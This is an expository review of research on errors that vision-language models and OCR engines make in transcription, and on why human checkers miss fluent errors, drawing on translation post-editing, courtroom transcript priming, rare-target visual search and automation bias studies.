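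Finally, a model's guesses come from its training data and may not match what the reviewer expects. Gardella and colleagues found that Surya, a VLM built for documents, often transcribed unclear print in Spanish reports as English words. A Spanish-speaking reviewer should spot these errors easily.

### Pages that contain odd words

In the main experiment of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee and colleagues took 1,455 web passages in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and turned them into clean, fully legible single-page documents. They then measured how much higher each of 15 systems' word error rate was on these pages than on the unaltered ones. A system that copies what is printed should do about equally well on both.

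| Kind of system | Rise in word error rate on English pages, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Traditional OCR engines | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| VLMs built for OCR | 0.1 to 3.4 |
| General-purpose VLMs, apart from Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6 to 6.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | at most 0.2 |

The kinds of errors that systems made on scrambled words help in judging how many would get past a reviewer. The two OCR engines never restored the original word. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 24% of its errors, and olmOCR, a VLM built for OCR, in 59%. Most of the remaining errors were close to the scrambled string or had no clear relation to either version, so VLMs probably leave the reviewer a mixture of plausible errors and many that still look garbled.

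The alterations also led to errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.4% of words wrong on unaltered pages, but on pages with scrambled words it got 2.9% of the *unscrambled* words wrong. If the same happens with real documents, a page with many misspellings or strange names needs a closer check, even in the parts that look ordinary.

Karamolegkou and colleagues found the same contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they jumbled letters as much as their design allowed, the median character error rate of the five VLMs rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for the two OCR engines. Rearranging whole words into a strange order made little difference. They point out that these results don't show that the models repair unfamiliar strings, because the models may just be worse at reading them. An example in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), by Liang, Ying and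 colleagues, fits that explanation. Two VLMs and an OCR engine all transcribed a natural passage perfectly, but on random text the VLMs got hardly any words right while the engine got most of them.

Gemini-3-Flash's results show why it is risky to treat all VLMs alike or to rely on one test. The model never restored a scrambled word on these pages, but a model of the same name gave the usual spelling for 11% of the misspelt signs in Cheng and colleagues' test.

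### Silent corrections

The researchers inserted the odd words in those experiments. Real documents contain their own misspellings and old spellings, and models sometimes replace those too.

The Uruguayan reports that Gardella and colleagues studied include the misspellings "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) and "permamentes". The most accurate model, a version of Qwen 3.6, was instructed to preserve spelling, but it corrected "avejas" and kept "permamentes". A reviewer who sees "permamentes" in the copy may wrongly conclude that the model leaves misspellings alone.

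Models make similar changes in other kinds of document. Vesalainen and colleagues found that Qwen changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ" in eighteenth-century books, even after further training on text that kept the old spellings. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a test of models on handwriting, includes cases where models corrected students' mistakes. A teacher who marked the transcription would give credit for an answer the student didn't write.

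Models sometimes make a text look older instead of more modern. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that models insert archaic letters into texts from a period that no longer used them. A reviewer who expects old letters in an old book could easily accept these.

Telling the model not to correct anything helps only partly. When Lee and colleagues added such an instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rose by 1.1 points on scrambled pages instead of 2.0. But its error rate on unaltered pages went up from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the instruction could do more harm than good on a collection with few misspellings.

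Whether a silent correction matters depends on how the text will be used. It may help someone searching for "ancient", but it removes evidence that a historian of spelling needs.

### Wrong words and wrong names

Other substitutions change the meaning. These are from Qwen's transcriptions of the eighteenth-century books:

| Printed | Transcribed |
| --- | --- |
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced |
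| the revolting barons are subdued | the revolted barons are subdued |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains |
| tarded not the execution | seemed not the execution |

Only the first two are likely to get past a careful reader of the copy. "Gentleman of the Britains" is odd enough to query, and a reader who knows the "Groans of the Britons", a fifth-century appeal to Rome for help, could correct it. "Seemed not the execution" is a clashing word error, though a reader might attribute its strangeness to the age of the prose. So a model that writes fluently still sometimes produces text that doesn't make sense.

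Names are the worst case, because a sentence usually gives little reason to prefer one surname to another. Gardella and colleagues found that VLMs replaced people's names with other people's, and one country with another. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page. A list has no surrounding sentence to make an extra name look out of place, and such an error could matter a great deal in an archive of a dictatorship's files.

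However, not all wrong names look right. In *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents by Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, a model turned the name "Suso" into "Süss", which passes as a surname. It also turned "Birgittiner", the German name for members of the Bridgettine order, into "Bisittiner", which is not a word but might pass with a reviewer who has never heard of the order.

Karamolegkou and colleagues' measurements of image gain suggest that only some models ignore the page when they write a fluent wrong word. In Greek, when olmOCR replaced a whole word, the image had contributed less than it did to the model's small errors in accents and similar marks, so the wrong word was likely even without the page. When Qwen3-VL-8B replaced a whole word, the image had contributed more than it did to small errors, which suggests that the model used the page but misread it.

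### How sharp is the contrast with OCR?

Some VLM errors are obvious. Karamolegkou and colleagues saw models repeat a word over and over, insert formatting code and write Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. Neither OCR engine did any of this. These errors are fairly rare, and the models fell into repetition on only 0.1% to 1.5% of Arabic lines. But a model that keeps generating can produce far more text than the page holds, which is why *OmniHandwritingOCR* reports character error rates above 100%.

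Gardella and colleagues also found that VLMs left out text at the beginning, middle or end of a page. These gaps can be much harder to notice than a repeated word, because the text on either side may still make sense together. In another case from *CHURRO*, a model that couldn't read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter wrote text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"), which is accurate but doesn't appear in the letter.

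VLMs often make fewer errors overall, which can outweigh a greater tendency to make plausible ones. On the 175 Uruguayan pages, the best VLM had a median character error rate of 1.7%, against 5.7% for the best OCR engine. Its mean was slightly worse, at 11.2% against 10.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages. On the eighteenth-century books, Qwen got 2.5% of words wrong, against 3.9% for TrOCR, a model built for text recognition. Even if the share of errors that were real words were 1.5 times as high for Qwen as for TrOCR, Qwen would still leave slightly fewer real-word errors.

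Comparisons of severity are mixed too. Nguyen and Zang found that a general VLM's letter errors produced real words far more often than chance, while an OCR engine's did so at close to the chance rate. But when they matched a VLM with the OCR engine EasyOCR on the number of character edits, the VLM's edits were more severe in Chinese and Vietnamese and less severe in English, French and Spanish.

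Karamolegkou and colleagues' Arabic results show why the share of real-word errors can mislead on its own. Their test had about 33,000 words. The table covers words that a system replaced with a string of different letters. Its last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| System | Misread words | Share that were real words | Real words | Nonwords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
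| Kraken (OCR engine trained on similar books) | 3,485 | 21.9% | about 760 | about 2,720 |
| Tesseract (general OCR engine) | 10,721 | 34.3% | about 3,680 | about 7,040 |
| olmOCR (VLM) | 7,218 | 50.4% | about 3,640 | about 3,580 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (VLM) | 7,585 | 49.9% | about 3,780 | about 3,800 |

"Real" here means that the string appears in a list of 31,243 Arabic words. The researchers didn't check whether each word fitted its sentence, so the count includes wrong words that clash with their context. It still gives a rough idea of what would remain after a perfect spell-check. Kraken would leave by far the fewest errors, so it is the best choice for a reviewer here, although preparing such an engine requires transcribed examples of similar books. Tesseract would leave about as many wrong words as either VLM, but before the spell-check they would be mixed with roughly twice as much obvious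 garbling.

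## Do people catch fewer errors when machine output is more fluent?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which people would correct an OCR engine's and a VLM's transcriptions of the same pages and experimenters would count the errors missed in each. Gardella and colleagues point out that research on correcting transcriptions has mostly dealt with traditional OCR errors, and that researchers understand little about how swapped or invented words affect a transcription's reliability.

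The closest study of transcription, *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (2023), compared how long people took to accurately transcribe scanned pages in Kwak'wala, an Indigenous language of Canada's Pacific coast, by typing from scratch or by correcting OCR output. Some of that output had already gone through a second program that repairs OCR errors. The software was older than today's VLMs, and the time people take doesn't show which errors they overlook.

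Machine translation offers better evidence because it went through a similar change. Statistical systems assembled translations from phrases in existing ones, choosing among candidates partly by how often short sequences of words occur. Their output often read badly. Around 2016, neural systems began to replace them. A neural system is a single network that learns from sentences paired with their translations and writes a translation piece by piece, much as a VLM writes a transcription. Its output usually reads well, even where it is wrong. Translators call correcting either kind of output post-editing. They do it with the source text alongside, so it resembles source comparison more than copy-only proofreading.

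### Students correcting Google Translate

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, had 28 students at a Japanese university correct a neural machine translation into Japanese of a 486-word English extract from Wikipedia about Steve Jobs. In 2014, Yamada had given 43 similar students a statistical machine translation of the same extract.

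| | Statistical output (2014) | Neural output (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major errors before correction | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors before correction | 12 | 17 |
| Share of major errors corrected, on average | 77.7% | 68% |
| Range among students | 41–93% | 40–90% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Effort, if translating by hand is 100 | 75 | 79 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the major errors in the neural system's output, but fewer than half as many major errors remained in their finished translations. The difference in the students' own estimates of their effort was not statistically significant, but the neural group made fewer changes to the text.

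The quality of a corrected text depends on two numbers:

errors left = errors made × share missed

By this calculation, about 6.9 errors remain in the statistical output (31 × 0.223) and 3.2 in the neural output (10 × 0.32). The neural version would have come out worse only if students had missed more than 69% of its errors. In general, if one system makes a third as many errors as another, its corrected output is worse only when people miss more than three times as large a share. Yamada's students missed about 1.4 times as large a share.

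The formula counts every error equally. A later reader may still notice a garbled word that survives correction and look it up, but probably won't notice a fluent mistake. A text with three fluent errors could therefore do more harm than one with seven obvious ones. Yamada also calculated the correction rates from major errors only, and the neural output had more minor ones.

### Did fluency hide the errors?

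Yamada attributes the lower correction rate to neural systems making the kinds of errors that people make. The statistical output contained many untranslated words, overly literal phrases and grammatical mistakes, which are easy to spot. Mistranslation was the most common error in the neural output, as it was in translations that the students wrote themselves.

One sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors that the 28 students left in the text. In the English source, Gil Amelio, who ran Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" for an operating system after Apple's own failed. In the neural translation, he moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese reads naturally and executives do change jobs, so the error is like a wrong word in a transcript that fits its context. Students edited this sentence less than the average sentence, and most of them missed the error.

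Yamada suspects that many students didn't understand "turned to" in this sense, in which case they couldn't have caught the error however closely they compared the texts. The fluent Japanese may therefore not have misled them. A person checking a transcription doesn't need that kind of understanding to see that an 8 is not a 6.

Students handled another error differently, editing the sentence more than average but often wrongly. The English says that Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the neural system wrote that he "became a member". Some students changed this to say that Jobs had invested money, which is true of his dealings with the company but isn't what the source says. Their version was still wrong, but it fit the context better than the original error. Someone checking a transcription can do the same by guessing at an odd word without opening the scan.

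These two sentences also had the highest error rates in 2014. The neural system had removed many of the easy errors and left some of the hard ones, which could by itself lower the correction rate. Suppose the neural version's 10 major errors were all among the 31 in the statistical version, and both groups of students missed them equally often. The 2014 students would then have missed 3.2 of those 10 (32%) and 3.7 of the other 21 (18%). The correction rate would fall from 77.7% to 68% even though no error had become harder to see.

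There are other reasons not to make much of the ten-point gap. The neural text had only 10 major errors, so the gap amounts to about one error per student. Yamada describes the correction rate as poorer in the abstract but reports in the conclusion that the difference was not significant. The two groups were three years apart and not from the same set of universities. The students were English majors who had taken two or three classes on post-editing. They did the work as part of a take-home exam with a week to finish, and Yamada did not control how long they spent on it. The study also used only one source text.

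### What professionals notice

Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators*, avoided some of these problems. They used both a statistical and a neural system to translate 1,000 English segments (roughly, sentences) from online courses into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. They then mixed the outputs and had the same professionals correct both.

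The translators marked fewer errors in the neural output in all four languages, by 7% in Portuguese and 27% in German. Most of the improvement was in word order and word endings. Mistranslations fell in German, barely changed in Portuguese, and rose slightly in Greek and Russian. In Greek, their share of all errors rose from 36% to 44%.

In one German sentence, the statistical system left out the main verb, producing something like "Would you only 10 materials that are most suitable". Anyone who reads German would notice. In a Greek sentence, the neural system translated a question about medical students who want to "opt out of doing abortions" as one about students who choose to do them. This reverses the meaning, but a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the grammar.

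The translators said they found the neural system's errors harder to identify, and their working times are consistent with this. When correcting neural output in German, they typed about a third less per segment but took almost as long, 73 seconds instead of 75. These differences were not statistically significant, and Castilho and colleagues did not count the errors the translators left behind. The study supports the idea that people find fluent errors harder to spot, but does not show that they miss more of them.

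Yamada cites a 2017 study by Lucia Comparin and Sara Mendes of a single set of English–Italian translations at a business. It found that post-editors had correctly revised 85% of the errors. Fluency errors declined, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. As in proofreading experiments, people were better at removing errors they could recognise from the text alone.

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) measured how often translation systems produce sentences that read well but are badly wrong. Their program flagged a translation if a language model scored it as fluent and it shared little of its meaning or wording with a reference translation. Across 36 systems translating TED talks from six languages into English, neural systems produced such sentences consistently more often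 than statistical ones, although the share was below 2% for every system. In one case, a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young came out as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".

That sentence would fool only a reader without the source. The test was designed to find complete failures like this one. It would pass a sentence with one wrong date or name, because nearly all the words would match the reference, so the 2% figure doesn't show how common small, plausible errors are. Martindale and colleagues tested no readers, so their results don't show how often fluent but wrong translations mislead people.

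### Correcting stronger systems

In *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), Liu, Riley and colleagues at Google had professionals correct two German translations of 460 English paragraphs, one by GPT-4 and one by a mid-ranked translation system. Expert raters then marked the remaining errors, and a formula turned their marks into a score, with lower scores meaning better translations.

| | GPT-4 | Mid-ranked system |
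| --- | --- | --- |
| Error score before correction | 3.30 | 6.45 |
| Error score after correction | 2.98 | 3.83 |
| Major errors before correction | 211 | 470 |
| Change in major errors | −4.3% | −41.3% |
| Major errors after correction (calculated) | about 202 | about 276 |

The pattern resembles Yamada's but is more extreme. Professionals removed two fifths of the mid-ranked system's major errors and hardly any of GPT-4's, yet the corrected GPT-4 text was still better. GPT-4's output had fewer major errors before correction than the other system's had after it, so by that measure GPT-4 would have been the better choice even if the professionals had missed every error in its output.

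The percentages measure the net reduction in errors, which can be lower than the share of errors people caught, because post-editors also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues found that correction made some paragraphs worse. An editor who fixed ten errors and made nine new ones would be counted here as having fixed one.

Liu and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that fluency hides errors. Post-editors changed 68% of GPT-4's paragraphs but only 35% of those by human translators, although GPT-4's translations had the better score. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar, and notice errors in machine text because its patterns are less familiar. This would fit Yamada's view that people struggle most with errors like their own. But editors may just have rewritten more of GPT-4's wording to suit their taste,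 since they changed its paragraphs about twice as often but improved its score only slightly more, by 0.32 against 0.26.

More recent studies of post-editing have mostly used neural systems that are not large language models. In one, the best machine output didn't lead to the best corrected text. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had people correct French translations of research abstracts about language technology without knowing which of three commercial systems had produced them. DeepL's raw translations scored highest, but after correction, Systran's scored 89.7 out of 100 and DeepL's scored 84.5.

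The different kinds of error the systems made may explain this. About 90% of Systran's errors were in language and terminology, and its style was often awkward, while about a quarter of DeepL's errors changed the meaning. Post-editors would therefore have had more visible problems to fix in Systran's text and fewer hidden errors to miss. The comparison used only 24 translated abstracts across the three systems, so a few easy or hard texts could also have produced the result.

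Knowledge of the subject made a larger difference. Specialists in language technology left 68 of 353 faulty passages (19%) untouched, while a group of translators and linguists left 131 of 358 (37%). The researchers had encouraged the specialists to work on their own publications, so many of them knew what the text should say. The other group had only four people, and they may have left some faults alone deliberately, because post-editors learn to make only necessary changes.

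Experienced translators also leave in serious errors that experimenters have planted. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professionals corrected neural translations from English into Italian and Dutch that contained 13 planted errors, such as negated statements, altered numbers and corrupted acronyms. Translators working on plain text fixed fewer of these than colleagues whose screens highlighted suspect passages, so they must have left some in place. Faster translators improved the text about as much as slower ones, so speed was not obviously the cause.

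Except where errors were planted, these studies count only the errors that a person found. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that people who mark errors in translations find more when they check the text again. If raters, like post-editors, miss fluent errors more often than obvious ones, these counts underestimate how many errors remain in the better systems' output.

### Applying the calculation to transcription

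Transcription is easier to score than translation. A sentence can have several good translations, but each character of a transcription either matches the page or doesn't, so a program can find every mismatch once someone has made a correct reference. A direct test on transcriptions would therefore give a better count of missed errors than any of the translation studies.

Until somebody runs such a study, the formula can show how much worse reviewers would have to be at checking VLM output for the extra misses to cancel out its advantage. The answer depends on the documents. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of an OCR engine's errors.

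- On Gardella and colleagues' Uruguayan reports, the best OCR engine's median character error rate was about 3.4 times the best VLM's. The reviewer would have to miss 67% of the VLM's errors before its corrected text became the worse one.
- On the eighteenth-century books that Vesalainen and colleagues studied, TrOCR got about 1.6 times as many words wrong as the VLM, so missing 31% would be enough.
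- In Karamolegkou and colleagues' Arabic test, the OCR engine Kraken misread fewer words than the VLMs did, so its corrected text would be better even if reviewers were equally good at catching both kinds of error.

The 31% figure is plausible. In laboratory proofreading, people missed real words that clashed with the context about 1.7 times as often as nonwords, which would raise 20% to 34%. But both kinds of software produce some nonwords and some real-word errors, so this ratio doesn't directly compare them.

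When people check a transcript without the source, they miss about 100% of the wrong words that fit the context, whichever system produced them, so for these errors the better system is the one that makes fewer.

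## What sways a checker who has both the source and the transcript?

A checker with the scan open can catch errors that no one reading only the transcription could. The 6 in the transcription and the 8 in the letter are both on the screen, and the checker can see the difference without knowing anything about chairs or halls. Yet people with the source still miss errors, as the translators in the post-editing studies did. One likely reason is that checkers seldom look at the source without expectations. They have usually just read the transcription, may have compared hundreds of lines without finding a difference, and know that the software is good. Psychologists have studied all of these influences, but mostly in people listening to recordings, searching pictures or monitoring machines.

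### What a transcript does to listeners

Much of the evidence on how a transcript sways the person checking it comes from criminal trials. Police sometimes record suspects secretly, and the recordings are often unclear, so Australian law lets detectives give the jury a transcript to help them make out the words. Judges tell jurors to listen carefully and treat the transcript only as an aid. A juror who follows that instruction is doing source comparison, with the recording as the source.

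Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, describe how a police officer's mishearing nearly reached a jury. In 1994 David Bain phoned to report that he had found his family murdered, and a New Zealand court later convicted him of killing them. While police were digitising the call for a retrial in 2009, an officer thought he heard the words "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he had misheard. The court cut those four seconds before the jury heard the call, and the jury found Bain not guilty.

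In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) tested what might have happened if the jury had seen the officer's version of the call. They played the call to 190 people and revealed the evidence in stages. According to Fraser's (2011) summary of the study, almost nobody heard the officer's phrase until somebody suggested it. About 30% of the people who received the suggestion then heard it, and roughly half of those still heard it after learning that the experts had rejected it. The other group had not received the suggestion and first met the phrase when they were told of the experts' rejection, yet 14% of them heard it too.

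In priming, something a person has seen or heard earlier changes how they perceive what comes next. Fraser and colleagues conclude that a judge's caution is unlikely to undo this effect. A general warning that the software makes mistakes may be no more effective for a checker.

The 2021 experiment tested whether a better alternative protects people from a wrong suggestion. Fifty students listened to fifteen seconds of the call as often as they liked. At first, about a third heard "I can't breathe" in the breathing, 38% heard no words, and nobody heard the officer's phrase. The experimenters then told them that "some people think they hear" one phrase, had them listen again, and did the same with the other phrase. Half the students got the officer's phrase first, and the others got it second.

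About half of each group accepted the officer's phrase, even though 84% of one group had accepted the more plausible "I can't breathe" a few minutes earlier, most of them with confidence. Only one of the 50 heard "I can't breathe" at every stage. The students were asked whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, so a yes does not always mean that they clearly heard it. But nearly all who accepted the officer's phrase when it came first expressed some confidence.

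A suggestion can sway listeners even if the person making it doesn't believe it. In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2018) used a minute of indistinct audio from another murder trial and made up a phrase, "Adelaide bank account", that loosely resembled some of the sounds. When 76 people transcribed the recording without help, one wrote the full phrase and 19 wrote "bank account". Fraser then asked 37 of them to find the phrase in the recording. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did.

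In that experiment, the made-up phrase worked far better than the phrase from the real police transcript, "At the start we made a pact", which 11 of 39 people could locate in the relevant part. Fraser attributes this to the made-up phrase fitting the sounds better. A VLM chooses its words partly from the image, so its wrong words will often fit the visible strokes fairly well and should therefore be strong suggestions.

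The priming also affected what people heard elsewhere in the recording. After looking for "Adelaide bank account", 11 of 30 people wrote "bank" in a different part, where only 2 of the 76 had written it before. Some said they could make out more now that they knew the subject. One wrong word early in a faint document could affect how a checker reads the rest of it.

People were a little more sceptical when they had to write the words down. Everyone in the group said they could find the phrase, but only 24 of the 30 who then transcribed the recording again wrote it.

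### When the source is a page

These experiments used sound. Unlike a recording, a page stays still, so a checker can examine one letter at a time. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that the problem with indistinct speech is less that it is hard to hear than that it can be heard in several ways. Similarly, faded typescript and difficult handwriting can be read in several ways, but clean print cannot.

In Kenneth Paap's experiment on recognizing printed words, which used rare words and their common lookalikes, showing people the rare word beforehand almost eliminated misreadings of it. A checker who has just read "branch" in the transcript has been primed with the wrong word, so they should be more likely to see "branch" when the page has "brunch". This is an inference, since the experiment primed people with the correct word.

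Bayes' rule shows how an unclear source can seem to agree with a wrong transcription. Suppose a smudge has damaged the date in the letter about the chairs, and the remaining strokes are three times as likely to come from an 8 as from a 6. Someone who looks at the scan first, with no reason to prefer either date, will think an 8 is 75% likely.

Now suppose that they have just read "6 May" in the transcription and believe that the software gets 95% of digits right. That belief makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of 6, and the strokes cut them by a factor of three:

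19 × 1/3 ≈ 6.3, or about an 86% chance of a 6

So the checker looks at the scan, reads a 6, and approves the line. They may say that the scan confirms the date, although the strokes were evidence against a 6 and only the transcription supported it.

Checkers go wrong here by applying the software's average accuracy to the places where it is least accurate. An accuracy of 95% usually describes a whole document, most of which is easy to read. Relying on the transcription this much would be sensible if the software were also right about 95% of *smudged* digits. But if its choice between 6 and 8 on a smudge is no better than chance, the transcription adds no information and the odds return to 3 to 1 for the 8.

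Reading the scan first lets the checker form an opinion before the transcription can influence it. If they read an 8 in the scan and then find a 6 in the transcription, they can look into the disagreement. If they read the transcription first, they may never notice it.

Checking the source first may not be enough, though. Fraser and Kinoshita expect that hearing the recording without a transcript makes people at least a little more critical, but they had no group that skipped this step, so they could not measure the benefit. All 50 of their students listened unaided first, and half still accepted a phrase that none of them had heard. A checker who glances at a faint word, thinks "possibly 8", and then sees a clear "6" in the transcription could accept the 6 just as easily. Writing down a reading before looking at the transcription should protect better, and doing this for the whole document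 amounts to transcribing it independently.

Knowing about the case can also prime people. Fraser and Kinoshita suspect that detectives usually get their mistaken wordings from what they already know about the investigation, not from listening many times. They cite Fraser and Stevenson's *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (2014) to support the view that a transcript is especially persuasive in a trial. An archivist who knows what a file is about can read faint words that a stranger can't, but is also more likely to see the words they expect.

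Priming should matter much less on a clean scan, because a checker who expects a 6 would usually still see a clear 8. Priming can therefore explain why people approve wrong readings of damaged pages. When the scan is legible, as it was for most of the substitutions that Gardella and colleagues collected, misses probably depend more on how carefully the checker looks.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

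Most of a checker's comparisons end in agreement. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people can miss more of what they are searching for simply because it is rare. People looked for target objects in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

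People also miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. When several kinds of target appeared at different rates, Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 11% of the common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of a very rare one. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a similar pattern across millions of searches in a game with 78 illegal items to look out for. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

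If the same holds for text, a checker who keeps finding garbled words could still overlook the one wrong surname. Experiments on agreement errors by Staub, Wolf and Dillon seem to conflict with this, because students caught more of the subtle errors once the experimenters had added blatant ones. But the blatant errors broke the same grammatical rule as the subtle ones, so they were arguably the same kind of target. Finding strings like "cbairs" may prepare a checker for more such strings but not for a wrong date.

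### Do people fail to see rare targets, or answer too soon?

Wolfe and colleagues argue that people who keep finding nothing start to end their searches sooner, in less time than they would typically need to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

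| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, answers final | False alarms, answers final | d′, answers final (calculated) | Missed, answers correctable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 10% |

People who could correct their answers at first missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the other group. Their corrections recovered many of these misses, and rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that most of the extra misses came from answering too quickly. Their title goes further than the data, because a study of ten people is too small to show that a rise from 4% to 10% is only chance.

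The d′ column suggests that people changed their threshold for reporting a tool. As tools became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, so d′ barely changed. On this measure, people could tell displays with a tool from displays without one as well at 2% as at 50%, but they had become more reluctant to say that there was a tool. The close agreement between the d′ values is partly luck, because the false alarm rates come from only about seven, four and six mistaken answers across the whole group. But *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) also describes a drop in both hits and false alarms as the typical result.

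Later work suggests that haste and reluctance are not the whole explanation. Eye-tracking studies summarised in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found that people often never looked directly at the rare targets they missed. An undo key can't help with a target that the searcher never noticed. When people did look at a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it than if targets had been common.

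Forcing people to slow down doesn't solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, which was to insert short bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had answered correctly. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts lowered people's threshold. (Planting errors in a transcription to keep checkers alert is a version of this remedy.)

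### How rare are errors in a transcription?

In laboratory studies, prevalence is the share of displays that contain a target. A transcription isn't divided into displays, so the prevalence of errors depends on whether the checker compares words, lines or whole paragraphs. On clean, unaltered pages, the small VLM that Lee and colleagues studied got 0.4% of words wrong. With ten words to a line, about 4% of lines would contain an error. If one error in five fits its context, fitting errors occur in 0.8% of lines, close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets. On these assumptions, people checking the output of a good system are searching for rare targets.

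The idea that the share of wrong lines sways a checker comes from picture search, since no experiment described here varied that share in a transcription. The closest tests with text are the two agreement-error experiments, in which adding errors seemed to lower the students' threshold.

How closely people's work resembles the laboratory task matters too. Participants in these experiments answered in a few seconds and then saw the next display. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and a 2003 study found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites more recent evidence that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the effect, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

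A program that shows one line at a time with an "approve" button closely resembles the laboratory task, including the same key press repeated hundreds of times. Fleck and Mitroff's results are a good reason to let people easily return to the line they have just approved. A checker who can see the whole page can already do this, and may miss fewer errors because of a hasty key press.

As in post-editing, missing a larger share of the errors need not leave more of them in the text. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' displays, people would miss 35 of 500 targets at a 50% rate and 3 of 10 at a 1% rate. The checker's time is less productive at the lower rate, because they examine as many displays but find 7 targets instead of 465.

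### Late in the session

The effects of rarity and fatigue are easy to confuse, because a long session of checking accurate output turns up few errors. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for infrequent events "vigilance". In experiments that began with Norman Mackworth's wartime work for the British air force, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported the occasional double step. They detected fewer of these after the first half hour.

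Such a decline may not fully apply to checking text. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in vigilance experiments watch for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A radar operator who drifts off for two seconds may miss the signal, but a transcription checker can reread the line, so the risk is that they move on without having taken it in.

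The decline may also happen because checkers become less willing to mark something as an error, as is usually the case for factory inspectors late in a shift. If so, reminding checkers how many errors to expect might help more than a rest.

Fleck and Mitroff's sessions lasted about 80 minutes, with a break offered after every 200 displays. Half of their participants searched for the rarest targets first and half last, and the order made no systematic difference. With only five people per order in each group, a moderate decline in performance over the session could have gone undetected.

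Dewis and colleagues tested whether people miss rare targets more often because their attention drifts. Sixty people each searched online for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present half of the time for some people and 10% of the time for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, how common the targets were explained little more.

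They still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, which seems wise. They did not control when people's minds wandered, and the link between rare targets and wandering was clear only for displays that contained a target, which made up just 10% of the rare-target condition. If rarity bored people, the other displays should show it too. Perhaps finding a T made people feel that they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reported wandering resulted from the miss rather than causing it.

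Mind-wandering is a particular risk for checkers because approving a line takes no thought. A person can press the key or scroll at a normal pace for several pages without comparing anything.

### Trusting software that is usually right

A checker may also look less closely because they believe there is little to find. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the task needs. Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring a reliable machine too little. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated automation bias as a fault in decisions and complacency as a fault in attention, but they argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

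Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person accepts something the machine got wrong. Accepting "6 May" is an error of commission, and failing to notice that the software left out a paragraph is closer to an error of omission.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even though other instruments on the screen, which were always right, contradicted it. A checker is in a similar position, with a scan that is available and authoritative but easy to leave unread.

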